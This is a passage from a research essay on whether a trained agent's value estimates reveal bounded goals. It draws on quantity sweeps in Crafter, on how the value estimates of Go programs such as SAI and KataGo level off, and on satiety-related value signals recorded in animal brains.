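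The agent has no memory and cannot see the game's record of completed achievements, so the researchers suspected that the critic was using the inventory as a sign of progress. To test this, they started from a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another. The critic's value estimate generally fell. This is the closest test to a sweep in the study, but it adds different kinds of item rather than more of the same one.

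A larger test used all 10,000 episodes. The researchers took one observation a fifth of the way through each episode and another four fifths of the way through, then swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the critic assigned both observations a lower value with the late-game inventory than with the early-game one. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen in 25% of pairs.

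Value falls as possessions accumulate, and a shrinking supply of points left to earn explains this better than the agent coming to have enough. Wood in the inventory means that the agent has already earned its point for collecting wood, and an iron pickaxe means that it has earned most of the points available. The open-ended agent in the toy world showed the same pattern when it had only five units to find.

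The swap also exposes a general weakness of quantity sweeps. Editing the inventory doesn't change the game's hidden record of achievements. If an agent received a full set of tools at the start of an episode, a perfect player would still have as much reward left to collect, and would probably collect some of it sooner. Yet the critic's estimate falls, because in training a full set of tools always meant that the agent had already earned the rewards for making them. The estimate could still be right about this agent, since its policy also depends on the inventory and may not make a tool that it already has. Either way, the amount an agent holds can affect the critic's estimate as evidence of what the agent has already done, apart from any use the agent has for it.

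Once the agent has unlocked all 22 achievements, its value estimate can fall slightly below zero. The only remaining rewards come from changes in health. Losing a health point gives an immediate reward of −0.1, while the +0.1 for regaining it comes later and is discounted. At this stage the agent often walks into lava, which ends the episode. These estimates don't show whether the agent would pursue a 23rd achievement if the game offered one.

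### Thirst, hunger and health

The study's other relevant test concerns water and food. The researchers chose states five steps before the agent drank, with water in view, and similar states five steps before it ate a cow. This gave 9,473 states for water and 9,692 for food, with at most one from each episode. In each state they set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's internal level of water or food to 0 or 9. They also compared each state with and without the water or cows in view. The difference in V between these two versions is the advantage of having the resource nearby.

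They expected this advantage to be positive and largest when both health and the internal level were low. This pattern held in 82.3% of the water states and 83.2% of the food states. It would hold in about 23% if the four advantages were independent noise centred on zero.

These percentages understate how strongly the critic responds to thirst and hunger, because they also require it to respond to health in the expected way. The separate comparisons are more informative:

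| Comparison | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| At low health, the resource helps more when the internal level is 0 than when it is 9 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| At an internal level of 0, the resource helps more when health is 2 than when it is 9 | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| The resource helps when both levels are low | 94.5% | 99.5% |

So water in the landscape adds less value when the agent has plenty inside it, as expected with satiation. But the researchers tried only two internal levels, 0 and 9. The advantage might shrink steadily up to 9, or it might reach zero at 5 and stay there. Two points aren't enough to tell these curves apart, and only the second would be a plateau below the maximum.

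Naderi and colleagues used the first suitable state in each episode, so in many of these states the agent may have been about to take its first drink, which earns a point. That reward would make nearby water valuable even to an agent with a full tank. A sweep meant to isolate thirst should use states after the first drink.

Also, the agent gets no reward for water as such. Running out lowers its health, and if it dies, it can't complete its remaining achievements. Water is therefore useful only for reaching something else, like the driver's fuel, and its value should depend on how much reward is left. Late in an episode, a thirsty agent with nothing left to achieve would lose little reward by dying, so its critic might respond only weakly to water even at an internal level of 0. An observer who sampled only late states could wrongly conclude that the agent no longer needs to drink.

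Health is different because the game rewards it directly, adding 0.1 for each point gained and subtracting 0.1 for each point lost. This is Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction rule with the target set at the maximum health of 9. As in the toy world, the rule makes value fall as the agent approaches its target. Early in an episode, the benefit of staying alive to earn achievements should outweigh this effect, so value should rise with health. Late in an episode, the effect could dominate, and value could fall with health. A sweep over health might therefore slope upwards in one set of base states and downwards in another, even with the same agent and reward rule.

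### A full tank and a met target

Even if someone ran the full sweep over water and found that value levels off near 9, the game's storage limit could explain the plateau. *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling* (2024) lists a maximum of 9 for health, food, drink and energy, so an agent already at 9 gains nothing from another drink, whatever its goal.

The toy world shows how complete this confusion can be. Give the open-ended agent with the holding reward a tank that holds only 9 units, so that taking another has no effect. Compare it with a threshold agent that has the same tank and loses a point after every step for each unit it is short of 9. With γ = 0.9, their values are:

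| Agent | n = 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, tank of 9 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 | 90 | 90 | – | – |
| Threshold 9, tank of 9 | −28.7 | −13.1 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Open-ended, tank of 17 | 83.3 | 107.1 | 128.6 | 141.3 | 147.0 | 161.0 | 170 |
| Threshold 9, tank of 17 | −28.7 | −13.1 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the values differ by 90 at every amount, so the curves have the same shape. An agent with n units earns n under one rule and n − 9 under the other, so the rewards always differ by 9, whatever the agents do. This makes every action gap the same under both rules, including the gap of zero at 9. A better critic could not solve this, because the two goals recommend the same behaviour as long as the tank holds 9.

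A larger tank distinguishes the two agents. With room for 17 units, the open-ended agent's value rises until it has 16, while the threshold agent's value still levels off at 8.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The first experiment that follows from that table is to raise the storage limit and see whether the plateau moves with it. The larger Craftax game already has a variable limit. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the maximum for food, drink and energy as 7 plus twice the player's dexterity, an attribute that the player can improve. Matthews and colleagues give 17 as the highest level, which corresponds to a dexterity of 5. An observer could vary the water level across its range at each dexterity. A plateau that starts near 9, then 11, then 13 as dexterity increases would suggest that the storage limit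 causes it, while one that stays at 9 would suggest a target.

It is hard to find an agent with enough experience of high limits. Players improve dexterity with points earned by descending to new floors, and the agents that Matthews and colleagues trained in 2024 did not reach the second floor below the surface even after 10 billion steps. A critic's output is unreliable for amounts that did not occur in its training. It would be simpler to train a new agent on a version of the original game in which the limit varies at random between episodes and is included in the agent's input.

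Even then, a curve that kept rising would show that the plateau at 9 came from the tank's limit, but not that the agent wanted water for its own sake. Water drains away, so a fuller tank lets an agent go longer before its next drink. A well-trained agent in a game with a higher limit should therefore put some value on a tenth and an eleventh unit, though probably less on each additional one.

An experimenter can test for exhaustion by restoring the supply of reward. In the toy world, this means putting a sixth unit within reach of an agent that has five. If the agent's value was zero because nothing was left to collect, the value rises to 1, as long as the critic can detect the new unit. If the agent's target was five, its value stays at zero.

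This is harder in Crafter because the agent can't see which achievements can still earn reward. Resetting the hidden record in the middle of an episode would leave the critic's input unchanged, so its output would stay near zero even though more reward had become available. The experimenter would have to add the record to the agent's input and retrain the agent, including some episodes in which achievements can be rewarded again. If exhaustion explains the plateau, the critic's value estimate should then recover when the record shows achievements that can still earn reward. Swapping inventories should also have much less effect, because the critic would no longer need the inventory to infer which achievements those are.

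To test how reliable the sweep itself is, which neither experiment would do, researchers could train several agents whose rewards they know. For example, some could earn a point for each unit of wood they hold, up to five, and others a point for each unit without limit. Both groups would need the same ample supply of wood and a storage limit far above five. Someone who did not know which agent was which would then try to sort them from their sweeps alone. Comparing how often a plateau appeared in each group would indicate how strongly a plateau suggests a bounded reward.

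### Other critics that receive a need as input

*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) also estimates a trained critic's value as a function of an internal need. It trains PPO agents to forage in a three-dimensional world. Each agent has a satiety level between 0 and 100 that falls steadily, rises when the agent eats good food, and falls further when the agent eats poison. The reward at each moment equals current satiety.

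The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of play and used a regression to estimate V from satiety. Satiety predicted value well in agents that received it as an input. In agents with neither that input nor any memory, it did not, because they had no information about how full they were. A flat line in a sweep may therefore mean only that the critic has no information about the quantity, so the observer should first confirm that the quantity affects the critic's output somewhere in the range.

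Satiety in recorded play varies together with everything else, so this analysis is not a sweep. For instance, an agent with high satiety has usually just eaten and may be standing in a patch with less food. The reward also makes this a poor place to look for a bounded goal, because it is the toy world's holding reward with a tank of 100, and a plateau near the top could come entirely from the tank. Sokoloski and colleagues found that agents which could sense their satiety were better at not overeating or using up the food around them. That makes sense even without a target below 100, because an agent that eats when full leaves itself less food for later.

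Agents with explicit setpoints would be better subjects, but researchers have mostly studied other questions about them. Laurencon and colleagues trained a network to estimate an agent's future deviation from its setpoints, and plotted the estimates across the map with one need depleted at a time. The estimated deviation was lower near the resource the agent lacked. This shows that the agent had learned where to go, but each plot holds the need at a single level. A later paper on the same approach, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), gave an agent setpoints of 1 and 2 for two resources and tracked its internal levels for up to 14,000 iterations, by which time they stayed close to those targets. The network has each level's distance from its setpoint among its inputs, so a sweep would only require varying those distances.

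The Q-values in *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) take needs such as thirst as inputs, so an observer could read the action gap directly instead of reconstructing it from V. The critics Metoyer trained also take the agent's needs as inputs, but each need has a target of zero and can't fall below it. A sweep on those critics would have the same problem as one on Crafter's water, because the target is at the edge of the possible range.

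The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) avoid that problem. The study is about whether agents learn to share food. It reports their survival times, distances from their setpoints and behavior, but doesn't plot value against energy. Its design would suit a sweep well, though, because in one of its environments energy can range from −1 to 1 and the setpoint is 0, midway between the limits. Each portion of food adds 0.1, and the agent uses 0.003 per step.

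The drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the amount by which the drive falls. Ignoring the small loss per step, an agent with energy s that eats a portion receives

$$100\,[s^2 - (s+0.1)^2] = -20s - 1$$

This is 9 when energy is −0.5, zero at −0.05 and −11 at 0.5. If an agent is trained only on its own drive, its action gap for eating should therefore turn negative close to the setpoint, or slightly above it if the agent allows for the energy it is about to use. An agent whose goal was to get as much energy as possible, and that stopped eating only because the episode ends above 1, would have a positive gap until energy reached about 0.9.

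## What happens when a Go program's value estimate saturates?

As a program that plays the board game Go extends its lead, its value estimate saturates, or levels off. Once far enough ahead, the program usually stops trying to increase its lead, as the plateau inference predicts. But some Go programs whose estimates level off in the same way keep taking points. Go is a cleaner case than Crafter because researchers know exactly what reward the programs learned from, and because a lead can grow far beyond what the goal requires.

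In Go, two players take turns placing stones. At the end, each player scores 1 for every point on the board they occupy or surround. The player who moves second also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins. The full board has 361 points, and a player can win by as little as half a point or by hundreds.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned from a reward that ignores the margin. A win by half a point earns as much as a win by 100, so the programs have a threshold goal for the final margin. The reward comes only at the end, and the critic, which Go researchers call the value head, estimates the probability of winning. (A network whose output can't exceed 1 would level off under any goal, but here the thing it estimates is itself a probability.)

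The plateau started just below the target in the toy world, but in Go it usually starts above the target because a lead in the middle of a game may not last. A player who is 1 point ahead with a hundred moves to go would be safer 10 points ahead.

### The whole curve for one position

AlphaGo's critic gives a single probability for each position. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, introduced a program whose network describes a whole curve instead. The network outputs two numbers, α and β, and the program uses them to calculate the probability of winning with any number of extra bonus points x:

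$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k+x)}}$$

Here α is the point difference the network predicts on the board, and k is the komi, which counts as negative for the player who gives it. The sum α + k + x is the player's expected lead. The curve is centred on a lead of zero, where the probability is 50%, and β sets how steep it is. Varying x while holding the stones fixed amounts to a quantity sweep.

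With β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| Expected lead | Probability of winning | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.0006 |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 |

One point changes the value estimate about 2,300 times as much in an even position as it does when the player is 30 points ahead. A real network's errors are likely to be much larger than the 0.00003 change at that lead, so the program has almost no basis for choosing between a move that keeps a point and one that gives it away.

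The steepness, β, changes during a game. Morandin and colleagues give its meaningful range on a full board as about 0.01, in the opening, to about 10, when the score is settled. The lead that gives a 99% chance of winning is 4.6 divided by β, which is about half a point at β = 10 and 15 points at β = 0.3. At β = 0.01 it is 460 points, more than the board holds, so a sweep in the opening might show no plateau at all. The program's goal is the same throughout, and the plateau's position here mostly reflects how uncertain the outcome is. Someone who mistook the start of the plateau for the target could conclude from a mid-game position that the program was aiming to win by 15 points, when a half-point win would satisfy its goal.

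The curve is also flat when a player is far behind. At 30 points behind, one more point adds only about 0.00004 to the value estimate, even though the player certainly doesn't have enough points to win. In Go the two plateaus are easy to tell apart because one is near 1 and the other near 0. If a critic's scale were unknown, an observer would need to see the rise between the plateaus to tell which was which.

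SAI's curve can't show that value levels off, because the formula guarantees that it will. The network sets only the curve's centre and steepness. Game results are better evidence, and a second *SAI* paper, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), reports some. On a smaller, 9×9 board, three strong versions of the program played a much weaker version under handicaps of up to 8 points. The strong versions won 16% of their games with an 8-point handicap, 64% with 6 points, 84% with 4, 94% with 2 and 97% with none. Reducing the handicap from 8 points to 6 raised their win rate by 48 percentage points, while removing the last 2 points raised it by only 3. So the true chance of winning also levels off, as it must when a program already wins nearly every game.

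Training a network to learn both numbers took some care, because each game ends in a single win or loss, which gives little information about what would have happened with a different komi. Morandin and colleagues started some training games from lopsided positions and changed the komi to make them even. In their earlier work on a 7×7 board, the network's estimates near the end of a game were typically within half a point of the real margin, and they could not get this accuracy without these extra games.

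### Points left on the board

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to the American Go Association's report, the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early in the game. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not the size of its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

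One close game is weak evidence that the program is indifferent to its margin, since Ke Jie may have played well. A player who is ahead and cares only about winning would also be right to give up three points deliberately to remove the last danger on the board. An indifferent player would lose points without gaining any safety. Both kinds of loss follow from a threshold goal, but only losses that gain no safety come from the flat part of the curve.

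In 2019, Morandin and colleagues tried to measure this waste by comparing Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaGo Zero, with a version of SAI set to aim for high scores. Each program played 200 games against the same weak opponent. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played each game. Leela Zero had won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves in 55% of Leela Zero's games and 90% of SAI's.

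Those two programs differ in more than how they treat points. A cleaner comparison uses the same SAI networks and changes only how the search uses their output. Normally the program compares moves by their probability of winning under the real komi. In the other settings, it applies a hypothetical penalty when it is ahead, which moves it back towards the steep part of the curve, and a hypothetical bonus when it is behind. The penalty can equal its entire lead, so that it evaluates every position as even, or the program can average over all penalties from zero up to its lead.

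With β = 0.3 and a lead of 30, the full penalty restores the value of one more point from 0.00003 to 0.074. Averaging brings it to about 0.015. The results below are for three strong networks playing white:

| How the program compares moves | Wins against a weak opponent | Average margin of those wins | Wins against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real komi | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% |
| Average over penalties | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% |
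| Full penalty | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% |

Averaging more than doubled the margin against the weak opponent and cost less than one percentage point in wins. Those extra points had been available nearly for free, and the networks already contained the knowledge needed to take them. The program left them on the board because its measure of success had gone flat. (Many games ended in resignation, so the researchers estimated the margins with SAI itself, using a method that an expert player had checked on 20 games.)

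Against an equal opponent, SAI won fewer games when it played for points, partly because the imaginary bonus makes a losing program overrate its chances. When Morandin and colleagues used one of the more aggressive settings only in positions where SAI was the favourite, its win rate against the weak opponent rose from 85.2% to 90.7%, and its average margin rose from 28.9 points to 36.2.

These experiments are a problem for inferring an agent's goal from its critic. All three rows of the table come from the same networks, so a sweep of the value head would produce identical curves. Yet one program gives almost no weight to a 31st point, while another tries to gain it. The programs behave differently because their searches use the critic's output differently.

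### A program trained on the score

A Go program can be rewarded for its margin instead of its probability of winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) did this on a 9×9 board by adapting Leela Zero to train on the final difference in points divided by 81, the number of intersections on the board. An extra point is then worth 1/81 whether the program is losing badly or already far ahead, so nothing in the training target makes the value estimate level off before the board is full.

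The program learned to play sensibly but not very well. It lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, despite holding a clear advantage several times. It tended not to sacrifice a few stones for a better overall result. In balanced positions it repeatedly pushed for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. After 1.4 million training games, its Elo rating was about 1,500 points below that of a comparable SAI network. By the usual formula, it would win about one in 5,600 games against that network.

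Morandin and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2018. Go programs judge a move by averaging over many possible continuations. If they average scores, a small chance of an enormous win can dominate the result. Suppose one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, while another wins by 20 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The average margins are 0.8 and 5, so a program that maximises its average score picks the second move and usually loses.

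This was a single training run, and it doesn't show that a score-maximising program has to be weak. With perfect play on both sides, the move with the best guaranteed score also wins whenever a win is possible. Training also selected for winning, because a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their games. Still, the program's behaviour fits its reward, which was only slightly higher for a narrow win than for a narrow loss.

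### A bounded curve with a moving centre

KataGo, a widely used open-source Go program, combines a strong preference for winning with a weaker one for points. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives each final margin x the following utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the program:

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

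The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the score term, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −c and c. The curve's width depends on the board's width, b, which is 19 on a full-sized board. In the main training run, Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days and to 0.4 after that. With c = 0.4, every win is worth at least 0.6 and every loss at most −0.6, so no number of points makes up for losing.

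Each time KataGo starts to search for a move, it sets the centre of the curve, x₀, to the final margin that its network currently predicts. If the predicted margin is a win by 30 points, the curve is steepest at 30. If KataGo then finds a way to win by 40, the next search will centre the curve on 40.

The table shows the value of one more point at different leads, with c = 0.4 and b = 19. The column for the winning term uses the earlier curve with β = 0.3, with its gains doubled because utility runs from −1 to 1. The score columns leave out uncertainty about the final margin.

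| Expected lead | Winning term | Score term if the centre stayed at 0 | Score term with a moving centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

In an even game, winning matters about eleven times as much as the score term. The two matter about equally at a lead of 12 points, and at 30 points the score term matters about 200 times as much as winning. The incentive from the score term doesn't fade as the lead grows, because KataGo moves the term's centre along with the lead. With a fixed centre, the incentive would fade, though much more slowly than the incentive from winning. The score term can still add only a limited amount to any one evaluation.

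Bounding the curve still affects the play KataGo prefers. Wu explains that it rewards simple and likely improvements near the expected score without giving too much weight to unlikely large gains. For example, a certain extra point and a 1% chance of 100 extra points have the same average, but the score term gives 0.013 for the certain point and about 0.0035 for the gamble. So KataGo always has a reason to take another point but, unlike a program that maximises its average score, has much less reason to gamble on an unlikely large gain.

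Later versions keep the same structure with different numbers. *gtp_example.cfg*, an example configuration file for KataGo, lists default weights of 1.0 for winning, 0.30 for a score term with a moving centre, and 0.10 for one with a fixed centre. It also pulls the moving centre 20% of the way back towards zero, up to a cap. At a predicted margin of 30, the centre would be at 24 if the cap allowed. With the width from Wu's paper, one more point would still add about 90% of the most it could add to that term.

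Because the centre moves, a quantity sweep would also fail to show that KataGo's objective rewards extra points. Suppose an observer sets up positions with leads of 0, 10, 20 and so on, and records how KataGo's network values each one at the start of a search. The curve is centred on the predicted margin every time, and the program treats results above and below that margin as equally likely, so the gains and losses in the score term cancel out. This leaves only the winning term, which levels off near 1 exactly as it would in a program trained only to win. Freezing the centre wouldn't help much, because the arctangent levels off as well. Either way, the observer would see a plateau and could wrongly conclude that KataGo's objective gives no weight to extra points.

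The action gap correctly distinguishes KataGo from a program whose only goal is to win. At a lead of 30, KataGo's value for a move that keeps an extra point is 0.013 higher than for one that gives it up, while the other program's difference is 0.00006. The observer has to compare moves within a single search, while the centre is fixed, and then repeat the comparison at larger leads after KataGo has moved the centre.

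In AlphaGo and Leela Zero, saturation in the value head predicts indifference to extra points, but the people making that prediction already knew that the reward was for winning and that the search used the win probability directly. Without that knowledge, the same curve would fit both a program that stops playing for more points and one that never stops. This problem could arise in any agent that judges outcomes against its current expectations, because a target that rises with each success is in effect an open-ended goal.

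The predicted score is an imperfect choice for the horizontal axis because it depends on how the program will go on to play, including any points it will waste. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer explains that different training runs seem to be slightly more aggressive or conservative, and that these small differences add up over a game and change the predicted score. An observer should therefore vary the komi, which is known exactly. This is easy with KataGo because its network takes komi as an input.

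Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the moving centre removes careless play. KataGo's project description lists less slack in winning endgames among the benefits of maximising score, but gives no measurements. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) includes a collection of endgame puzzles with exact scores and optimal moves, built for another purpose but suitable for such a test. Researchers could vary the komi so that KataGo was 1, 10 or 30 points ahead in the same puzzle, then run it with its score terms switched on and off. If saturation causes the careless play, the version without score terms should lose more points as its lead grows, while the version with a moving centre should play about equally well at every lead.

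## Do value signals in animal brains fall when a need is met?

Hunger and thirst in animals offer another check on the method because they are known to be bounded. An animal that has had enough stops eating or drinking and may refuse more. If value signals reveal bounded goals, the signals recorded in animal brains should fall as these needs are met, and many do. However, some value-encoding neurons in monkeys kept responding as before while the animals became sated and lost interest in working.

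Most of these experiments record the brain's response to an offer, such as a picture that signals juice. This response is closer to the toy world's action gap than to its value function, because it reflects how much value one more portion would add. It should therefore shrink towards zero as the animal fills up, and turn negative past a setpoint. Few studies measure enough levels of need to trace that curve, and most compare only a deprived animal with a sated one.

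### Two juices in one offer

A monkey that has had enough of one juice will pick a different juice every time, which shows its preference but not how strong it is. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) measured the strength by using offers that could contain two juices. In a typical test, one offer held 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice. The other held 0.3 ml of grape juice plus some blackcurrant, which the researchers varied until the monkey chose each offer half the time. At first this took 0.1 ml of blackcurrant, so the grape juice was worth as much to the monkey as 0.5 ml of blackcurrant.

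As the monkey drank, balancing the offers required more and more blackcurrant. If it required 0.3 ml, for example, the same grape juice would now be worth only 0.3 ml of blackcurrant. The measure is relative, because the balance would stay the same if both juices lost value equally. Over 74,659 choices, two monkeys lost interest in water and in grape, strawberry, mango and apple juice faster than in blackcurrant. None of these drinks became worthless, since the monkeys would still give up a little blackcurrant to get more of them.

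The researchers also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Of 424 neurons, 98 encoded the value of the chosen offer, and 82 of those changed their responses as the monkeys became sated. One neuron at first fired more for larger amounts of grape juice. After the monkey drank its fill, the neuron's peak response to grape juice was 75% lower and no longer differed detectably between three amounts. Its peak response to blackcurrant fell by only 29% and still varied with the amount. The flat response to grape juice looks like a plateau, although the monkey's choices showed that it still placed a small value on extra grape juice.

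The direction of change was less consistent. Some neurons fire more when value is higher and others fire less, so a loss of value should lower the response of the first type and raise that of the second. The researchers tested them both when one of the two offers was empty and when neither was:

| Type of neuron and test | Response fell | Response rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires more for higher value, one offer empty | 31 | 21 | 3 |
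| Fires less for higher value, one offer empty | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| Fires more for higher value, neither empty | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Fires less for higher value, neither empty | 14 | 9 | 9 |

When one offer was empty, 46 of 86 neurons changed in the direction expected from a loss of value, compared with 25 of 70 when neither was empty. Some of the other changes may reflect blackcurrant becoming more valuable relative to the other drink, but the direction of change in a single neuron is a poor guide to whether value fell.

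The population as a whole matched the monkey's choices more closely. When the monkey chose between an offer containing both blackcurrant and grape juice and an empty offer, the weight of blackcurrant relative to grape in its choices rose from about 0.8 to 2.1. In the combined responses of 32 neurons, which the researchers had not selected for changing with satiety, the same weight rose from about 0.7 to 1.9.

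### Dopamine before and after a meal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release in several other brain regions. Brief bursts of it often track the reward prediction error, which is how much better things turned out than the animal expected. A cue that predicts food raises the animal's expectations, so it triggers a burst, which should be larger if the food is worth more. Food that arrives exactly as expected triggers little dopamine release.

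Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, measured dopamine in eight rats that could press one lever for a food pellet and another for sugar solution. Before some sessions, the rats had free access to one of these rewards for an hour. The cue for that reward then triggered less dopamine release than usual. The sugar cue triggered more than usual after the rats had eaten pellets, but the response to the food cue showed no reliable change after they had drunk sugar solution.

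The signal also took time to adjust to the change in need. On the first trial after free access, dopamine responses to both cues were lower and did not reliably differ from each other. A difference appeared moments later, while the rat was pressing the lever and waiting. But the rats apparently had to taste the rewards in their new state before the cue responses fully separated. When the rats were hungry again in the next session, those responses returned to normal immediately.

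Dopamine responses may also indicate roughly where a target lies. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, delivered salt solution into the mouths of sodium-deficient rats. In the rats that became sated, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before their behaviour changed, and only after they had received enough sodium to replace what such rats typically lose. An observer who knew nothing about the deficit could have estimated its size from the timing of the drop, though the estimate might have been too high.

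For food, the decline seems more gradual. *Striatal signaling tracks naturalistic short-term fluctuations in hunger-satiety* reports that the rise in dopamine as animals approach food shrinks as they eat more pellets. Whether a change is visible also depends on what the signal is plotted against. In *Data from: Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2026), many dopamine neurons track changes in hydration that come tens of minutes after drinking, so a plot of their activity against the amount just swallowed would miss this response.

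In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine responses in mice can also turn negative. When the mice were short of water, drinking water raised dopamine activity, while concentrated salt water raised it briefly and then pushed it below its starting level. When they were short of salt, salt water raised dopamine and plain water lowered it. A model with drive-reduction reward reproduced the main pattern.

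Researchers can change the brain's hunger signal without changing how much an animal has eaten. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, used a drug to activate hunger-promoting neurons in mice with free access to food and water. The average response of individual dopamine neurons to a food cue rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations above baseline, but their response to a water cue did not rise. This experiment is close to a quantity sweep, although it has only two levels. Even without the drug, the neurons responded moderately to both cues, so a signal can follow a bounded need without reaching zero when that need is met.

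Dopamine responses can fall because an animal has learned to expect a reward, even if no need has been met. Zhou, Yousuf and colleagues (2026), in *A ventral tegmental area GABAergic projection to the ventral pallidum*, gave mice the same nutritious drink after a cue for 25 sessions. The dopamine response to the drink fell by about 70% as the mice learned to expect it, though with only four mice this was not statistically significant. A different pathway from the midbrain responded to the drink just as strongly after 30 sessions. That pathway barely responded to water in mice that had drunk freely, but did so strongly after 18 hours without water. It would be a better place to look for satiety because learning affects it less.

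Dopamine can also vary with how well an animal is performing. Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, found more dopamine during stretches of good performance at 12 of 16 sites in monkeys' caudate nucleus, but at only 10 of 21 in the neighbouring putamen. These stretches lasted tens to hundreds of trials, so an observer could mistake a lapse in performance for satiety. Hunger can also suppress dopamine rather than raise it, as *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* describes in the tail of the striatum, the larger structure that contains the caudate and putamen.

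### Caudate neurons that did not respond to satiation

The clearest counterexample comes from the upper part of the head of the caudate nucleus. Hori, Mimura and colleagues (2021), in *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, trained monkeys to release a bar when a red spot turned green. A picture at the start of each trial showed whether the reward would be small or large, and whether it would come almost at once or after about 3 or 7 seconds. The monkeys released the bar too early or too late more often when the reward was small, when it was delayed, and when they had already drunk a lot. The researchers used these errors to estimate motivation, which fitted a simple product:

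$$\text{motivation} = \frac{R}{1+kD}\times F$$

Here R is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is how steeply the monkey discounts delayed rewards. The fraction is the delay-discounted value. F is the remaining need, which falls from 1 as the monkey drinks. If k is 0.1 and the picture signals four drops after 10 seconds, the discounted value is 2. If F falls to 0.67, motivation drops to 1.34, but the discounted value is still 2.

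Of 150 neurons, 100 responded to the picture, and 27 of those encoded the discounted value. During a typical recording of 120 trials, the estimated motivation of the three monkeys fell by 16%, 33% and 17%. Satiation had a significant effect on three of the 100 neurons that responded to the picture, but on none of the 27 that encoded discounted value.

These results are better evidence against a large effect of satiation than against a small one, because the recordings covered only about an eighth to a quarter of the trials that a monkey completed in a day. One analysis compared the first half of each recording with the second. Even if firing had fallen in proportion to motivation, the average in the second half would have been only about 8%, 18% and 9% lower in the three monkeys. Another analysis related firing to the reward accumulated so far, which avoids averaging over halves but covers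 the same narrow range.

In three monkeys, temporarily silencing the region disrupted the normal pattern of errors across reward sizes and delays, but two of the three still made more errors as they became sated. In a separate task without long delays, two monkeys continued to respond normally to reward size and satiation. Information about need must therefore be able to affect behaviour through another route. Hori and colleagues suggest that regions further downstream combine this information with the discounted value.

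### Reward and need in the ventral pallidum

The ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum, might combine information about reward and need. Fujimoto, Hori and colleagues (2019), in *Signaling Incentive and Drive in the Primate Ventral Pallidum*, recorded 102 neurons there and 106 in another part of the caudate while two monkeys worked for one, two, four or eight drops of liquid. Some neurons in both regions carried information about both reward size and satiation. For example, one caudate neuron fired more for larger rewards and less as the monkey became sated. Whether caudate activity appears to fall with satiation may therefore depend on where in the caudate one records.

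But neurons that combined reward size and satiation in the way motivation requires were no more common than chance would predict. If 40% of neurons tracked reward size and an independent 25% tracked satiation, 10% would track both by chance alone. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that these regions carry the two signals separately, and that the brain may combine them downstream.

Satiation rises with time spent working, so some of these neurons could have been tracking time or fatigue. In the ventral pallidum, however, more neurons tracked satiation in sessions where rewards accumulated quickly than in slower ones (24 versus 16). Silencing this region also stopped the monkeys from taking longer to begin trials later in a session, as they normally did.

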